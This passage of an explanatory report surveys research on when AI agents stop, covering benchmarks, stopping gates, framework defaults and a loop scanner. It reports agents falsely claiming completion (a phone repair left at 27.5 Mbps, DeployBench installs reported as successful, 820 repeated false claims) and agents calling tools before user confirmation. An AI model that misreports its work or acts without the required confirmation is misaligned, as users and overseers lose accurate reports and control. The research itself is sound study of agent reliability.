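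Nothing in these runs depended on the tags. In one run, GPT-5.5 completed the task even though both of its mid-task reports were wrong.

### The unfinished speed repair

τ²-bench also has a mode without a customer, in which the agent works alone and ends the run by calling a tool named done(). In one such run, a GPT model was repairing a phone's data connection. The benchmark required a speed of at least 200 megabits per second, and the measured speed was 27.5. The model called done() anyway, and the runtime ended the run.

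This was a wrong stop, and it didn't involve any of the added tags. Both numbers needed to detect it existed, so a program that compared them could have rejected the call. It is unknown whether the agent would then have repaired the connection.

In this mode, 63 of GPT-4.1's 114 runs and 30 of GPT-5.5's scored zero. Wang and colleagues caution that a zero doesn't by itself show that the model falsely claimed completion, so these counts don't measure how often agents make the mistake seen in the speed repair.

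### A scripted test of reporting

In real conversations, most checkpoints fall wherever the agent happens to speak. To control where they fall, Wang and colleagues wrote StageIF, which has 12 scripted scenarios, half about scheduling and half about customer support. Each scenario stops at five fixed points, where the model has to give its next reply. At four of them the model should report the stage, and at the fifth it should call a tool without reporting. The earlier turns are scripted, so a mistake at one point doesn't affect the next.

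In one example, a user asks an agent to move a meeting and then notify the participants. The agent has moved the meeting, so it should now report that the task has progressed but isn't finished. It can fail in four ways:

- It acts instead of reporting, by sending the notifications straight away.
- It omits the report and writes only that it will notify the participants next.
- It gives a malformed report, for instance with the closing tag missing.
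- It gives a well-formed report with the wrong stage, such as "completed".

Six of the seven models in the main test, all except GPT-5.5, reported correctly significantly more often once the task was finished than before, with gaps of 29 to 89 percentage points. Qwen3.5-35B had the largest gap. It reported correctly 98 per cent of the time at the end, but only 3 per cent after the first step and 1 per cent when it was ready to act.

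Few of these failures came from reporting the wrong stage. When the agent was ready to act or had just finished the first step, 48 per cent of the time the models called a tool instead of reporting, and 25 per cent of the time they omitted the report. The tool calls are more serious when the agent is ready to act, because it should wait for the user's confirmation, and acting without it breaks a rule that protects the user. After the first step, an agent that goes on to notify the participants is doing what the user asked, and fails only to tell the runtime about it.

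The duty to report caused some of these tool calls. When Wang and colleagues removed it from the prompt, six of nine models spoke and acted about as often as before, but two spoke more often, by 10 and 16 points.

### Reminders and supplied stage information

Putting the correct stage in the prompt made little difference, which suggests that not knowing the stage was not the main reason the models failed. For the six models with a significant gap, the results are consistent with the added information closing at most a sixth of that gap. StageIF therefore mostly measures whether a model delivers a report when one is due, rather than whether it can work out how far the task has progressed.

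At the two hardest points, a reminder just before the reply reduced omissions from 25 to 17 per cent, but the rate of tool calls made instead of reports barely changed (48 and 50 per cent). Correct reports rose only from 11 to 14 per cent. Letting models reason before answering didn't close the gap either. However, models added a marker to the final reply 99 per cent of the time when instructed to, so they can produce a fixed marker when the task is over.

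Asking directly worked much better for missing reports. When the agent still needed information from the user, models asked only to classify the stage were right 98 per cent of the time. But asking again didn't correct wrong reports. In all 820 cases where a model had claimed completion too early, it repeated the false claim. A runtime that asks "are you sure?" may recover a report the model omitted, but it shouldn't treat a repeated answer as new evidence, for the same reason that repeating a faulty check doesn't help Wald's sequential test.

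False claims of completion were also easy to provoke. When one step remained, Wang and colleagues withdrew the tool for that step and stated that another system would handle it. The share of replies that falsely claimed completion rose from 6 to 64 per cent. A model may have taken "completed" to mean that it had nothing left to do, but a runtime that treated the tag as a statement about the user's task would have stopped before the participants were informed.

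### When reports control the run

Wang and colleagues then let eight models carry out the 12 tasks in a simulated environment under different stopping arrangements. With the first, the runtime ended the session if a reply to the user had no stage marker or claimed completion. With the second, it ignored markers and handed control to the user whenever a reply contained no tool call, as the ordinary agent loop does. With the other two, the runtime worked out from its own records whether the task was finished, and if not, told the model to continue. Each arrangement ran 576 times:

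| Arrangement | Task completed | Ended by a missing marker | Ended by a false claim of completion | Stalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage marker | 40.8% | 22.7% | 1.6% | 33.3% |
| No tool call | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 45.5% |
| Runtime's records | 40.8% | 0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| Runtime's records, with permission to use defaults | 81.1% | 0% | 0% | 18.6% |

A run stalled when the agent handed control back to a user who had nothing to add. The marker arrangement applied its protocol strictly, and it lost far more runs to missing markers than to models' false claims that they had finished. The effect of the marker rule varied widely between models. Removing it raised the number of runs Qwen3.5-35B completed from 2 to 51 out of 72, but lowered the number for the larger Qwen3.5-122B from 50 to 32.

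The last two rows show that detecting the true state isn't enough. In both, the runtime correctly detected that the task was unfinished, but the model completed it twice as often when the message to continue also told it to use default values for anything missing. The user's messages in the first two arrangements gave the same permission, so the last row is the fairer comparison with them.

Wang and colleagues stress that they compared whole set-ups. Only the marker arrangement included reporting instructions, and the runtime arrangements also changed who asked the model to continue. The tasks are few, short and artificial. Each name refers to a model together with the settings used to run it, so the results aren't a ranking of the models. They show how the models behave but not what they represent internally. The τ²-bench reports and these runs are separate experiments, so the wrong mid-task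 tags in one can't explain the failed tasks in the other. Wang and colleagues recommend only that, where a program can check the state independently, the decision to continue shouldn't rest on a model's report alone.

### A separate stopping step in search

Many agents spend most of their time searching, and have to judge when they have found enough. Kausik, Swaminathan and Kallus (2026), in *The Context Gathering Decision Process*, treat this as a decision problem with a hidden state. The hidden state is everything the agent could search, such as a codebase or the web, and each action reveals a small part of it. The best agent maximises

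E[Success − λ · Σ Cost(aₜ)]

Success is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The sum adds up the cost of every action aₜ, and λ is the weight on those costs.

Their algorithm keeps a belief state with two parts, a list of established facts and a list of open questions. Each round has four steps:

1. Assess whether the facts are enough to answer the user's question, and stop if they are.
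2. Otherwise, choose a search aimed at the most important open question.
3. Run the search and read the result.
4. Add new facts, close the questions they answer and add any new ones.

Most existing agents leave some or all of these steps to a single model call. Kausik and colleagues took two of them away from the agent. A separate model call updates the belief state instead, and a program they call the exhaustion gate ends a search that has stopped making progress.

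The gate measures how similar each query is to recent ones by dividing the number of words they share by the number of distinct words they contain in total. It also measures what share of the retrieved passages is new. In one tested setting, the gate fires when the similarity is at least 0.6 and the new share is at most 0.3 for two rounds in a row. If the folder agent searches for "Dogwood invoice script" and then for "Dogwood invoice price script", the queries share three of four distinct words, a similarity of 0.75. The round counts as stagnant if only one of the five passages returned is new. After a second such round in a row, the program makes the agent answer from its belief state.

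Kausik and colleagues tested both changes on four existing designs for search agents, using GPT-4o mini to answer questions about long conversations, Wikipedia articles and code. On the Wikipedia questions, which require several linked facts, a common type of agent called ReAct scored 29.6 per cent with its full history. Its score fell to 12.2 per cent when the researchers wiped its memory after every step, then rose to 36.8 per cent when they added a belief state written as ordinary notes. With a belief state in a fixed data format, it scored only 30.1 per cent. Agents scored higher with notes than with the fixed format in ten of 12 comparisons, partly because the fixed format led the model to fill the list of open questions with statements that there was no evidence.

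The gate did best on the code questions with IRCoT, a design that alternates between reasoning and searching. It raised accuracy by 16.2 percentage points and saved 39 per cent of the tokens. Asking a language model to judge whether the search had stalled worked less well with both prompts tested. A prompt that favoured continuing used 159 per cent more tokens than running without a gate, and a neutral prompt saved 56 per cent but lowered accuracy by 5 points.

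That was an unusually favourable case, since IRCoT had repeated near-identical searches in 197 of its 260 runs on those questions. The gate barely changed ReAct's accuracy on two of the three sets of questions. It also slightly lowered the scores of a design that always runs four rounds and so had little to gain from stopping early. The study doesn't show whether models newer than GPT-4o mini need the gate.

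The gate also can't detect whether an agent has succeeded. It detects when more of the same searching is unlikely to help, which is a reason to give up or try something else. If the folder agent's searches keep returning the same three scripts, the gate will end the search whether or not a fourth script reads Dogwood.

### Stopping too early

*DeployBench* (2026) tested whether agents can install and run the software that accompanies research papers. Of 181 failed runs, 102 ended because the agent chose to stop rather than because it ran out of time or steps. In 60 of those, the agent reported success although the installation failed verification. In another 32, it reported only partial success, which was closer to the truth, but stopped anyway.

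GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro chose to stop in a total of 32 failed runs, and in every one they had first run a meaningful check. They had tested the wrong target, used a weaker test than the verifier's or overlooked a requirement specific to the task, so telling them to test their work before finishing wouldn't have been enough. The folder agent would make the same mistake if it confirmed that Dogwood's files had reached the archive but never ran the invoice script. *DeployBench* recommends that agents derive their completion check from the paper and its code before they rely on it.

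*When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) proposes taking the final decision away from the agent. The agent submits a certificate citing evidence for each requirement, and an ordinary program checks it against a trusted list of requirements and a record of events that the agent can't alter. This would catch unsupported claims but miss any requirement that nobody had put on the list, which is the difficulty with Dogwood.

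### Stopping too late

*Diagnosing with Insights* calls late stopping a "termination miss" and defines it narrowly, as an agent continuing to reason or call tools after giving its final answer. A coding agent can also waste effort earlier, between solving the problem and submitting the solution.

In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) measured how long coding agents keep working after they first reach a correct solution. They saved the code after every step and, once the run was over, ran the benchmark's hidden tests on each distinct version to find the first correct one. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks, the median successful run with Qwen3-Coder reached a correct version at step 30 and ended at step 48. With Laguna-XS.2, another open model, the figures were 38 and 95. In their main tests, the median share of steps that came after the first correct version ranged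 from 35 to 60 per cent, depending on the model and benchmark. Newer commercial models had the same delay, with a median of 54 per cent for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 36 per cent for GPT-6 Luna.

Agents spent 48 to 63 per cent of these later steps on checks and another 15 to 29 per cent on looking through the code. In 1 to 8 per cent of the runs that reached a correct version, the agent later broke it and finished with an incorrect one.

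Much of this work was reasonable because the agent couldn't see the tests used to grade its code. On the Python tasks, Qwen3-Coder's first edit was already correct in 82 per cent of the runs that reached a correct version. But submitting every first edit would have solved only about 36 per cent of the tasks, down from the 44 per cent it did solve. For Laguna-XS.2 on tasks in nine programming languages, the same policy would have cut the success rate from 48 to about 25 per cent. The measured delay is therefore an upper limit on the possible saving, because only an agent that already knew the results of the hidden tests could avoid the whole delay.

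### Recognising a failed search without stopping

An agent may judge the evidence correctly and still not act on it. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions to answer and a search tool that could fail without warning. A failed search returned an unrelated paragraph. In some runs the tool recovered after one to three failures, so giving up at the first bad result was also a mistake. The agents had eight actions and could answer from memory if they stopped searching.

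Seven agents called failed search results useless 97 to 100 per cent of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven kept searching instead of answering in at least 93 per cent of cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose to answer in only one of 284 such cases. When the experimenters forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

Zhang and colleagues investigated what made the agents stop by comparing decisions taken at the same step. An agent that responds to accumulating evidence should stop more often after only useless results than after a history that includes something useful. None of the four open models did so without help. When told their budget, the smaller models answered at the last possible action, and when the budget doubled from 8 actions to 16, they waited until the 16th. Writing the stopping rule into the prompt worked only partly, and showing three of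 the models their count of useless results didn't make them act on it.

The experimenters then enforced the rule in the runtime, so that after five consecutive useless results the agent could only answer. Average success rates rose by 3 to 10 percentage points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. This shows that an agent's judgment can be good enough for a program to use even when the agent ignores it. But telling the agents their budget raised success about as much for several models, and more for one, so in those cases enforcement mainly reduced the number of searches. Claude Sonnet 5 partly followed the evidence without help, and its overall gain from the rule wasn't statistically significant.

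The choice of five also suits this experiment, where the tool never failed more than three times before recovering. If a tool takes longer to recover, the rule can make an agent give up just before a search that would have worked.

### Unanswerable and underspecified tasks

An agent should report when a task is impossible, because more work can't help. Kausik and colleagues included 440 questions that had no answer because they attributed an event to the wrong person. One question was what grandma had given Melanie, but the gift in the conversation had gone to someone else. An agent found the passage about the gift and answered "a necklace" after two rounds, without checking who had received it.

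The fixed-format belief state raised the score of MemGPT, an agent that manages its own memory, by 33 percentage points on the unanswerable questions but lowered it by 5 on the answerable ones. A likely reason is that the repeated "no evidence" entries were correct when no answer existed but misleading when one did. Ordinary notes had the opposite effect on ReAct, which gained 6 points on answerable questions and lost 6 on unanswerable ones. A developer therefore has to decide how bad a false answer is compared with a needless refusal before choosing a record format.

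When a task is underspecified, an agent should ask a question instead of refusing. The small model in Sun's scheduling test often failed to ask and created the meeting too early. The agents in the stalled StageIF runs made the opposite error by handing control back to a user who had already given them permission to use defaults. An agent that asks more often will act too early less often but stop unnecessarily more often, so a test has to include both tasks that require a question and tasks that don't to show whether the agent's judgment has improved.

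Tests of this ability can also mislead if they fix the number of steps. Zhang and colleagues point out that one abstention benchmark gives agents a fixed search budget, which acted as a deadline in their own experiments. An agent could then score well by giving up when the budget runs out rather than when the evidence shows the task is hopeless.

### The crowding-out hypothesis

One hypothesis is that agents keep working after they finish a task because their context is full of leads, tools and unsolved problems. A language model continues the text it is given, and this material makes many further actions plausible, so the model is less likely to stop. Suppose the folder agent finds an old password for a backup server while it archives Alder. The password is still in its context after the last folder is done, and may prompt it to log in and tidy the server as well. If this hypothesis is right,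 the risk is greatest when a task has obstacles that fill the context with leads, the model is capable enough to follow them, and it has many tools.

Some evidence fits the idea that acting competes with reporting. In a follow-up to the withdrawn-tool experiment, Wang and colleagues varied the tool's availability separately from the statement that another system would take over. All eight models reported more often when the tool was withdrawn. But some of the extra reports were correct and others falsely claimed completion, so removing the tool didn't make the models better at judging whether they were done. Vercel and GitHub have also reported better results after giving their agents fewer tools, though a higher success rate doesn't show that the agents had previously failed to stop.

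Other results count against the idea that a fuller context causes the problem. In StageIF, reports were best at the end of the task, when the context was longest. Zhang and colleagues found that agents kept searching when they had judged almost everything in their context useless. When Kausik and colleagues wiped their agents' memories after every step, the agents searched for more rounds on average in eight of nine comparisons and for the same number in the ninth. They had probably lost the findings they needed to answer.

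The delays in *Termination Lag* don't settle whether agents know when they are finished, because an agent that can't see the tests has a good reason to keep checking. A direct experiment would give agents the same task and restrictions, separately vary the number of tools and the amount of usable material in the context, and count the actions they take after reaching the goal. None of the experiments described here did this.

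## Stopping rules and boundaries in deployed agents

Developers who deploy agents have to choose a stopping rule before experiments have shown which one works best. Many start from a framework, a ready-made runtime to which they add a model, tools and a prompt. If they don't write their own rule, the framework's default becomes the agent's halting criterion.

### What ends a run in 17 frameworks

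In an appendix to their study of progress reports, Wang and colleagues surveyed 17 widely used frameworks to find out how each runtime determines whether to continue after a turn, and where it gets the information to do so. They fixed their categories in advance and supported each classification with a quotation from the framework's documentation or code.

| What ends a normal run | Frameworks |
|---|---|
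| the model replies without a tool call | OpenAI Agents SDK, Claude Agent SDK, LangChain, LangGraph's ready-made agent, Vercel's AI SDK, Agno |
| the model calls a special finishing tool | smolagents, Google ADK, AutoGPT |
| the model writes an agreed phrase | CAMEL, AutoGen |
| a signal from the model, of an undocumented kind | MetaGPT, Mastra |
| a condition or count kept by the runtime | LlamaIndex, Dify, Semantic Kernel |
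| undocumented | CrewAI |

A signal from the model therefore ends a normal run in 13 of the 17 frameworks. Two of the 13 also offer another way to end a run. LangGraph lets a developer lay out the steps as a graph and write code that chooses the next step from recorded state. Google ADK's older loop combined a finishing tool with an optional cap on the number of rounds. Several other frameworks in the group also have caps, which stop the run if the model never gives the signal.

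A finishing tool distinguishes an agent's claim that it is done from a question to the user, whereas a reply without a tool call could be either. The claim can still be false, as the unfinished speed repair showed.

The three frameworks that stop on the runtime's own information don't necessarily have more information about the task. Semantic Kernel's recorded rule is a cap on rounds, five by default, and the number of rounds doesn't show whether the folders are in the archive. LlamaIndex stops when a workflow step returns a "stop event". The developer writes that step, and could have it ask a language model whether the work is done and return the event if the answer is yes.

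Wang and colleagues chose the frameworks to cover the field, not at random, so 13 out of 17 isn't an estimate for all frameworks, let alone for all agents in use. They collected the evidence in August and early September 2026, and defaults can change. The survey still shows what a developer is likely to get without writing a stopping rule.

### When silence counts as completion

Wang and colleagues also read the source code of five runtimes that ship inside finished products. Home Assistant runs household devices, Pipecat and LiveKit Agents handle spoken conversations, OpenHands writes software, and Pydantic AI is a more general toolkit. All five continue or stop based on tool calls or their results, and none requires the model to output a progress report first.

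Small details of a tool can then determine when the agent stops. Home Assistant calls the model again as long as the last message is a tool result, up to ten times. In Pipecat and LiveKit, a tool that returns nothing doesn't trigger another call to the model. If the folder agent ran on either runtime and its copying tool returned nothing on success, the agent would stop after copying Alder, and the tool's developer would have set a halting criterion unintentionally.

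The runtimes also differ in what they do when an agent reaches the cap. In LiveKit, when an agent reaches its maximum number of tool steps, the runtime makes the model answer once more without tools, so the user isn't left with unexplained silence.

OpenHands's code defines a finished status for runs that have "completed the current task" and another status for runs that are "stuck in a loop or unable to proceed". A separate detector assigns the second status. But the runtime marks a run as finished whenever the model replies with text and no tool call. If the folder agent wrote, "I can't tell whether Dogwood is in use," OpenHands would record the task as completed.

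This qualifies the earlier point that a record kept by the runtime is more trustworthy than one kept by the model. The runtime detected only that a reply contained no tool call, but the label it stored implies much more. A developer who measured success by counting finished runs would count every run in which the agent gave up and replied without a tool call as a success.

### Step limits, approvals and corrections

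In Vercel's AI SDK, an agent's default step limit depends on its class, which a developer may overlook. According to the SDK's *Loop Control* documentation, a ToolLoopAgent stops after 20 steps by default, to prevent runaway loops and the bills they cause. A WorkflowAgent has no default limit and continues until the model stops calling tools or something else ends the run. The SDK's two lower-level functions for generating text stop after a single step. A developer who relied on ToolLoopAgent's default limit will therefore lose it by moving the agent to WorkflowAgent.

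The kit logs a warning when its default limit of 20 cuts off a run that could have continued. It logs no warning if the developer set the limit, even if they also chose 20. This distinction is sensible because the developer might not have known about the default.

An agent limited to 20 steps can take more than 20 actions, because a model can request several tool calls in one step. An agent that deletes four folders per step could delete 80 before reaching the limit. A step limit keeps down the cost of a run, but it's a poor safeguard against irreversible actions, because even the first one may do harm.

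Developers can also write their own stop conditions, which the kit checks after a step's tools have returned their results. A condition that ends the run when the agent calls the deletion tool would therefore take effect after the first deletion. If the tool requires approval, the loop instead ends before the tool runs and waits for someone to decide. The developer needs the approval requirement to protect Dogwood, because the stop condition would protect only the folders that came after it.

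Two examples in the documentation show that a stopping condition written in code may still depend on the model. One ends the run when the model's text contains "ANSWER:", so it relies on the model's own statement that it has finished. The other ends the run when the estimated cost of the tokens used so far passes 50 cents, regardless of what the model writes about its progress.

An experimental feature called steering lets a user send a correction while the agent is working. The runtime adds the message to the context only after the current step and all its tool calls have finished, so writing "leave Dogwood alone" cannot stop a deletion that is already under way. Even if the message arrives in time, the model may not follow it.

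If a user's message is still undelivered when the model gives its final answer, the runtime adds a step so that the model can read it. A user who writes "stop" at that point therefore gives the agent another turn. If a stop condition ends the run first, the message is never delivered, although the kit reports this to the application. A user who wants to end the run therefore needs a button that calls a separate function to abort the loop.

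### Finding loops that no limit covers

Frameworks have offered limits for some time, so the practical question is whether developers use them correctly. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang et al., 2026) studies "infinite agentic loops", in which an agent can keep calling models, tools or other agents because no effective limit covers the path that leads back to the start. The paper cites user complaints, including one about CrewAI agents that kept delegating work without end and one about a LangGraph agent that looped until it hit the framework's limit.

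Searching for the word "while" in the code would not find most of these loops. In LangGraph, a loop can consist of two declarations, one that step B follows step A and one that A follows B. Many ordinary loops are harmless too. Hou and colleagues therefore built a scanner that examines an agent's code without running it:

1. It translates the code into a common vocabulary of model calls, tool calls, additions to stored history, exits and limits. For this it needs a description of how each of eight frameworks behaves.
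2. It joins these items into a graph whose arrows show what can follow what.
3. It looks for groups of items in which each can be reached from all the others, since any such group contains a way back to the start. It keeps those that the agent can actually enter and that include a costly call or a growing history.
4. For each group, it works out what decides whether the loop continues, such as a counter, a model's output, a tool's result or an error, and whether a limit covers the whole path.
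5. A language model, GPT-5.5, reviews the remaining cases and can only dismiss them, for reasons that the code has to support.

The fourth step is the most important. An exit that depends on what the model writes doesn't count as a limit, and neither does a cap on only part of the path. If the folder agent starts a helper limited to 20 tool calls, and the runtime starts a new helper each time an evaluator rejects the result, the run as a whole has no limit even though each helper does.

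The paper's worked example comes from bisheng, an open-source project. One of its functions calls models from the company Moonshot in a loop that continues as long as the stated reason for the end of the model's reply is a tool call. In each round, the function calls the model and goes through the tools it requested. For a web search, it adds the model's message and the search request to the history, then sends the longer history back to the model. When the model stops requesting tools, the function returns the answer.

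Only the model can end the loop, since the function has no cap on rounds and no time limit. If the model requests any tool other than a web search, a break command ends the inner loop over the requested tools, but the outer loop would then send the same history to the model again.

Long runs use disproportionately many tokens because the history grows each round. If the history starts at 1,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 each round, the model processes a total of 55,000 tokens in ten rounds and about five million in a hundred, or about 92 times as many.

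### What the scan found

Hou and colleagues scanned 6,549 Python projects that use language-model agents. The graph analysis produced 340 candidates in 264 projects, and the language model reduced them to 74 reports. Two researchers then read the code and confirmed 68 of the reports, in 47 projects. The other six had limits that the scanner missed, such as a counter kept outside the loop or a framework's default.

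| Kind of loop | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|
| retrying after an error or a rejected output | 17 |
| repeated tool calls | 16 |
| conversation between agents | 14 |
| cycle in a workflow | 9 |
| messages fed back into the agent | 7 |
| agents that rerun, delegate to or evaluate others | 5 |

The theory of when to give up applies well to the retry loops. In LiteRAG, the agent asks the model for a plan and repeats the request, with no limit on attempts, until a program can read the answer. The code discards the error message each time, so the next request includes nothing about what went wrong. In an assistant published by Nvidia, when the model returns an empty reply, the code adds the instruction "Respond with a real output" and tries again, also with no limit.

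Both loops treat every fault as temporary, like the hypothetical agent that never stopped retrying because its model contained no permanent faults. A cap on retries would help even if the developer knew nothing about the cause. If half of all replies were unreadable at random, five attempts would produce at least one readable reply in 97 per cent of cases. If the fault persisted, the loop would stop after the fifth attempt and pass the problem to a person or another program.

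The 68 cases are a lower bound on the number of such loops in the projects. The scanner covers only Python and eight frameworks, so it would miss anything written with Vercel's kit in TypeScript. It also doesn't flag agents that make no progress but have a limit. Hou and colleagues compared its reports with those of two other methods and found seven genuine cases it had missed. They ran those methods only on the 264 projects that already had a candidate, so nobody looked for missed cases in the other 6,285. The language model also discards real cases. In three runs on the same 340 candidates, it kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed loops.

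The figures also don't measure how often agents fail. The 47 projects are 0.7 per cent of those scanned, but the scan didn't run any of them. If the model returns a readable plan on the first attempt, LiteRAG's loop ends and the missing cap makes no difference. The risk depends on how often the model's output goes wrong, how many people use the agent, and whether any of them deliberately tries to keep it busy, which Hou and colleagues list as a threat. The study shows that developers release agents with this defect and what it looks like in code.

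The scanner's graph is an explicit model of the program it examines, so comparing the scanner with other methods is relevant to the dispute about explicit models. Codex, using the same language model but not the graph, reviewed the 264 projects and found 50 of the 68 confirmed loops, raising a total of 140 alarms. It failed or exceeded the three-minute limit in 75 projects. The graph alone flagged all 68 loops but also raised 272 false alarms, so the language model's judgment was useful too.

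The comparison wasn't quite fair to Codex, because the 68 loops are by definition ones the scanner found, and a longer time limit might have helped Codex. Even if Codex found all seven loops the scanner missed, its total would be 57 of the 75 known loops, against the scanner's 68. The scanner also used about 4,200 tokens per project, compared with Codex's 142,000. Bounded loops suit an explicit model, though, because nearly everything the scanner needs is written in the code.

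### Failures in recorded runs

Logs of actual runs can show whether agents stop at the wrong time, which code alone can't. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, developed a scheme for classifying such failures called MAST, short for Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. They derived it from more than 1,600 recorded runs in seven frameworks. It has 14 kinds of failure, and three of them concern the end of a run:

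- The agent is unaware of the conditions for termination and fails to stop.
- It terminates prematurely.
- It verifies its work incorrectly and concludes that it has succeeded.

The Berkeley team and colleagues at IBM applied the scheme to 310 runs of an agent that investigates faults in computer systems. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail Using IT-Bench and MAST* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) reports results for three models. Recall is the share of correct findings that the agent's answer included.

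| Model | Runs | Mean recall | Kinds of failure per failed run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 100 | 75.5% | 2.6 |
| Kimi-K2 | 105 | 28.6% | 4.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 105 | 12.4% | 5.3 |

Kimi-K2 had the most trouble with stopping. Premature termination was 46 per cent more common in its failed runs than in its successful ones, and unawareness of the termination conditions was 43 per cent more common. It thus tended both to quit just before solving a problem and to carry on indefinitely. A cap on steps would prevent only the endless runs, and a low cap would cut off more runs just before they reached a solution. For Gemini-3-Flash, the largest difference was in incorrect verification, which was 52 per cent more common in failed runs. The agent often found the right signals but ended the run before checking them.

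These percentages compare failed runs with successful ones, so they don't measure how often agents stopped wrongly. They also don't establish a cause, since a hard problem may make an agent more likely both to fail and to stop in confusion. Sebin and colleagues are also inconsistent about incorrect verification, calling it the strongest predictor of failure in one place and a recoverable fault in another. They explain that an agent that verifies badly has at least tried to verify, and can sometimes recover.

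More than 90 per cent of Kimi-K2's successful runs contained repeated steps, because checking the same measurement several times is a normal way to find out whether a system is stabilising. Gemini-3-Flash repeated itself less in its failed runs than in its successful ones. A detector that ended every run with repeated tool calls would therefore stop many runs that were heading for the right answer. Kausik and colleagues' exhaustion gate avoids part of this problem by also checking whether the repeated searches return anything new, but an unchanged reading from a monitoring system may be the evidence the agent needs.

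In an earlier version of the analysis, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) interpret the confusion about stopping as a sign that agents lose track of their overall state. This interpretation is close to the argument for an explicit world model, and some of the logs fit it. GPT-OSS-120B lost part of its conversation history in 24 per cent of runs, and as the runs grew longer it lost track of the alerts it was supposed to investigate. Keeping an updated list of open alerts would be an obvious thing to try.

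A different problem appeared in 92 per cent of Kimi-K2's failed runs, in which the agent's actions didn't match its reasoning. It often identified the correct next step and then ran a redundant or irrelevant command. An accurate record of the situation wouldn't obviously help an agent that already knows the right step but doesn't take it. The agents that judged their search results useless and kept searching had the same weakness.

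In about a quarter of its failed runs, Kimi-K2 also drifted from the task after a tool returned a minor error, abandoning the fault it was investigating to repair its own scripts. This resembles what the crowding-out hypothesis predicts, since the agent took on more work when new problems appeared in its context. But these runs failed, so they don't show an agent continuing after it had reached its goal.

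Sebin and colleagues recommend that a program, rather than the model, decide when the agent stops. The program should move the agent through fixed stages, detect loops, and let a run end only when a tool supplies evidence, such as an alert clearing. This works for an agent that repairs a fault. If the agent only has to name the cause, the alert will stay on whether the diagnosis is right or wrong, so the program has nothing to check.

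The support for this advice comes from other experiments. According to Sebin and colleagues, prompt changes and similar manual fixes improved performance by up to 15.6 per cent in earlier work, while structural changes improved it by up to 53 per cent. Both figures are best results, not averages. The structural changes included a program that enforces termination and an additional agent that summarises the state of the work for the others, so the larger figure can't be credited to the stopping rule alone. Nobody has rerun the 310 investigations with a maintained record of the system or a fixed stopping rule to see which failures would disappear.
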